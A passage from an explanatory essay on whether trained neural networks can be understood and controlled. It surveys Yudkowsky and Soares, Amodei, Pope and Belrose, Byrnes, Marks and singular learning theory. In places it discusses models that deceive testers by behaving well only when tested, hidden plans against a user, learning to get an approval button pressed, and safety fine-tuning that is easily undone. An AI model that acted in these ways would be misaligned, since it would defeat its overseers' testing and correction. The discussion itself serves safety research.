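They contrast this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, whose engineers could have said exactly what every number in it meant. Interpretability is far from that standard. They describe how the research lab Transluce studied a small Llama model that ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Some of the most active parts of the network had previously responded to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, and as a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates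 and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the work but noted that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

The argument explains well why a complete and correct account of gradient descent can be so unhelpful. It doesn't show that higher-level understanding is impossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that. They once urged a foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability. They guess that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it needs to be, a range too wide to test. Researchers have come much closer to the Deep Blue standard with small networks, such as the one for modular addition.

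### Grown more than built

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees that current models are opaque but is more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he repeats Chris Olah's saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener who chooses the species, supplies water and light, and puts up a trellis determines roughly where the plant will grow but not its exact shape. Amodei lists other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain.

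Amodei also thinks the gap is dangerous, because developers who don't understand a model's mechanisms can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. They can find "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only by trying them. Testing for deceit is especially hard. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since a deceptive model may behave well during the test.

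But he does not expect the gap to last. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would provide something like an MRI scan for AI that could diagnose problems in even very advanced models. His evidence included more than 30 million concepts that Anthropic had located in one model, Claude 3 Sonnet, though he thought even a small model might contain a billion. He also cited an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

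The comparison with plants supports the claim about structure better than the claim about danger. Developers, like Wattenberg's gardener, can rely on experience, which is a good guide to a language model's ordinary behaviour. Experience helps much less with behaviour that would appear only in situations that no earlier model has been in.

### Shaping a network without decoding it

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose reject the argument that AI is dangerous because neural networks are opaque. In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They call AIs "white boxes" because developers can read and change every weight, which nobody can do with a brain. The gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each weight to change anything a developer can measure, even if nobody knows what that weight does.

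Pope and Belrose apply this to hidden aims too. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their argument that if a model were secretly planning to kill its user, gradient descent would make such planning less likely. They say training could take apart the circuitry for the plan and turn it into circuits that improve performance.

Soares answered that having the weights is very different from understanding them, and that interpretability is progressing slowly. He also expected a better understanding of networks to help people make them more capable before it helped make them safe. Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, because the argument is about optimization and doesn't depend on interpretability.

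Byrnes wanted both sides to stop using the terms "white box" and "black box" and to agree on two facts. The first is that it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model wrote "apple" after some prompt and not "banana", whereas the designers of an aircraft that pitches left in thin air could probably explain its behavior quite quickly. The second is that developers can inspect every weight in a language model and run gradient descent on it, which is impossible with even a mouse's brain.

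In an earlier exchange with Belrose, he had used simpler devices to distinguish being able to change something from understanding it. Someone can easily understand a basic thermostat but be unable to adjust it because the dial is broken, or easily adjust a sealed box using knobs on the outside without knowing what is in it.

Byrnes's main objection was that the essay applies only to AI trained much like current language models. If a system keeps updating its weights while it works, tests of an earlier version may no longer apply. Belrose replied in a comment on Byrnes's post that the argument covers any system that developers align with this kind of direct optimization, and that they can include continued learning in their experiments. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* objects that read and write access to the weights doesn't let developers control what an AI thinks about.

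Sam Marks, another researcher who commented on the post, agreed that developers have advantages, including access to the weights and control over the training environment. But he doubted that the training signal would always favour the right goal. Suppose people press a thumbs-up button whenever an answer makes them happy. A model could learn to make people happy or to get the button pressed. If the two have always happened together during training, it isn't obvious which goal the model will learn.

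This is the most serious difficulty for Pope and Belrose. As with the addition table with three missing cells, the loss does not distinguish between mechanisms that fit the training examples equally well. Belrose answers that gradient descent is strongly biased toward simple solutions and that a secret plan would be useless extra machinery.

The small networks only partly support this answer. In Nanda and colleagues' network, weight decay apparently removed memorized answers once a more efficient circuit had formed. But the network also kept a frequency in its embedding that nobody has found a use for. And a preference for simplicity doesn't help when the unwanted mechanism is the simpler one, as "get the button pressed" might be.

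Belrose also suggested that developers could address undesirable leftovers from earlier training by having the adjusted model generate text and training a new network from scratch on that text. This would remove anything that leaves no trace in the text, but the new network's behaviour in situations the text doesn't cover would still be uncertain.

Goodfire's *Intentional design* proposes a middle course, in which developers use interpretability tools to influence what a network learns from each training example. Goodfire thinks many attempts to use interpretability during training fail because they work against gradient descent, and it wants to avoid doing that. It accepts that training is the right way to shape a network, but assumes that developers will train networks better if they can see what the network is learning.

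### A science of how data shape networks

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, treat the kind of problem Marks raises as central. Most current methods of alignment (getting an AI to try to do what people want) change the training data. Developers fine-tune a model on chosen examples or on people's preferences between answers, and rely on training to turn the new data into new internal structure. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that nobody understands this process well enough to be confident in the result.

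They illustrate the risk with singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning that covers models in which different weights can produce the same function. Suppose a network could learn either the intended solution or a shortcut, which is simpler but has a slightly higher loss. Leaving out smaller terms, an ideal Bayesian learner that has seen n examples compares the two as follows:

log (odds of the shortcut) = Δλ log n − Δℓ n

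Δλ is how much more complex the intended solution is, and Δℓ is how much higher the shortcut's average loss is. With Δλ = 50 and Δℓ = 0.001, the log odds after 100,000 examples are 576 − 100, or 476 in favour of the shortcut. After a million examples, they are 691 − 1,000, or 309 against it. The shortcut remains more probable until about 670,000 examples, even though the intended solution fits the data best.

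The trade-off resembles the one Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to in-context learning. The theorem is a proof of concept and doesn't forecast what a real model will do, because it is about Bayesian inference and gradient descent may behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment, on in-context linear regression, in which training did approach a simpler solution before settling on a more complex one. The formula also can't reveal an unknown shortcut, because it compares two solutions that someone has already identified.

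They add that current safety fine-tuning is easy to undo, which suggests to them that it makes only shallow changes. They propose two lines of research, which they call learning to read (interpretability) and learning to write (working out which patterns in data produce which behaviour). Reinforcement learning makes both harder, because a model that learns by acting also influences the data it learns from.

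They answer the objection that such understanding may be unattainable by saying that interpretability has already found rich structure in large models. They concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may still be intractable.

### Are the published cases typical?

Researchers choose which networks to study and which results to write up. Mechanisms that people can understand are easier to publish, so the literature probably makes trained networks look easier to understand than they are. Surprising mechanisms are more interesting, so the literature probably also makes networks look harder to predict than they are. For example, what Elhage and colleagues' transformer with no layers would learn could have been derived in advance, which makes it a less interesting example for an argument about unpredictability. Potts (2025) observes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability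 research* that the number of success stories is rising fast, but that number doesn't show how often researchers fail.

One sound case is enough to show that a gap existed, so selection doesn't threaten that conclusion. Some studies also report failures, as Zhong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues did for many of their networks. But selection matters a great deal for claims about large language models. Without a complete list of what such a model can do, nobody can say what share of its abilities researchers have explained.

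Results from toy tasks may not carry over to large networks. If Lillicrap and Kording are right about compressibility, modular addition is closer to tic-tac-toe than to Go, and its neat solution gives false hope of finding one for language. Experts' failure to foresee the mechanism of a one-layer network also doesn't show that they have no chance with a large one. Few people had tried to predict the small network's mechanism, and larger networks may be more regular in some respects. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that extra capacity may let models settle on simpler structure that many of them share. Only work on large models can show whether this outweighs the greater complexity of tasks like language.

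### Does it only look predictable afterwards?

Hindsight is a poor guide to what people could have predicted. The Fourier algorithm can seem inevitable to anyone who has just read about it, but some of the expectations researchers have stated were wrong, including Chughtai and colleagues' expectation about simple representations.

Prediction can also look harder than it was, because researchers seldom write down what they expect a network to learn. In a fair test, experts would describe the mechanism before anyone examined the network, and they would get credit for a correct general idea even if the details were wrong. By that standard, predicting that "the network will place the numbers on circles" would have been a considerable success, even without naming the five frequencies.

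### When does an unforeseen mechanism matter?

A mechanism that nobody predicted can still produce exactly the behavior the network's developers wanted. For example, someone who only needs correct sums from the modular addition network can ignore the circles it uses to compute them.

That reassurance depends on checking every sum, and nobody can check every prompt people might give a language model. With the two small models trained on repeated strings, a difference in behaviour that the losses did not reveal could be predicted from the weights. The mechanism therefore matters more in practice the further a model's future inputs differ from those its developers have tested.

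Engineers and doctors also rely on many things that they can't derive from theory. Byrnes acknowledges, as exceptions to his point about aircraft, that some drugs work although nobody knows why, even after extraordinary efforts to find out, and that a plant breeder may not know why a cabbage that needs less water has oddly coloured stalks. The early steam engine came from practical tinkering rather than theory.

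Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the steam engine to argue the opposite. As engineers pushed engines to higher pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led governments to begin safety investigations, and making engines safe came to require a deeper understanding of thermodynamics. They expect that advanced AI will similarly face conditions far from those of its training. The history supports their point about extreme conditions, but it also shows that people can get a lot of use from a machine before they have the theory.

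Amodei's point about deceit is a better reply to the comparison with drugs. A drug can't behave differently because it is in a clinical trial, so a trial can establish that it works without explaining how. A model that could recognize a test might behave differently during it, which would make good results weaker evidence and some knowledge of the mechanism useful even after extensive testing. This argument applies only to properties a model could hide, which don't include ordinary arithmetic mistakes.

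### What should "understanding" require?

Some of these disagreements are factual, and experiments can show how often training removes mechanisms that don't help performance, whether larger networks are easier to interpret, and whether anyone can name a mechanism in advance.

Other disagreements are mostly about the word "understanding". Lillicrap and Kording largely agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that the training code is clear and the trained network is obscure. Lillicrap and Kording count knowledge of the code as understanding because it helps people build and change networks. Yudkowsky and Soares want to know what the numbers inside a network mean. A developer could meet the first standard and fail the second, and no experiment would show which standard is correct.

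Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a demanding standard for explanations. An explanation must be about the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, describe how causes lead to effects, and be open to refutation. Nanda and colleagues' account of how a network performs modular addition meets this standard well. Knowing the training setup falls short because it explains where a network came from rather than how it produces an answer.

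*The pragmatic interpretability trap* applies a similar distinction to Activation Oracles, tools that answer questions about a model's internal states. These tools may be useful, but the post argues that usefulness is not the same as understanding. Someone who only wants a warning when a model misbehaves could accept this and still use them.

Belrose doubts that anyone could intuitively grasp a complete description of a language model, because it would be too complex to hold in mind. On this view, researchers can only interpret selected parts, and different interpretations suit different purposes, as with a book or a poem. Byrnes and Belrose agree that nobody can quickly explain why a model wrote "apple", but they disagree about whether developers need that explanation to make a powerful model safe. The answer depends on how well training alone can control the model's behavior in situations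 nobody has tested.
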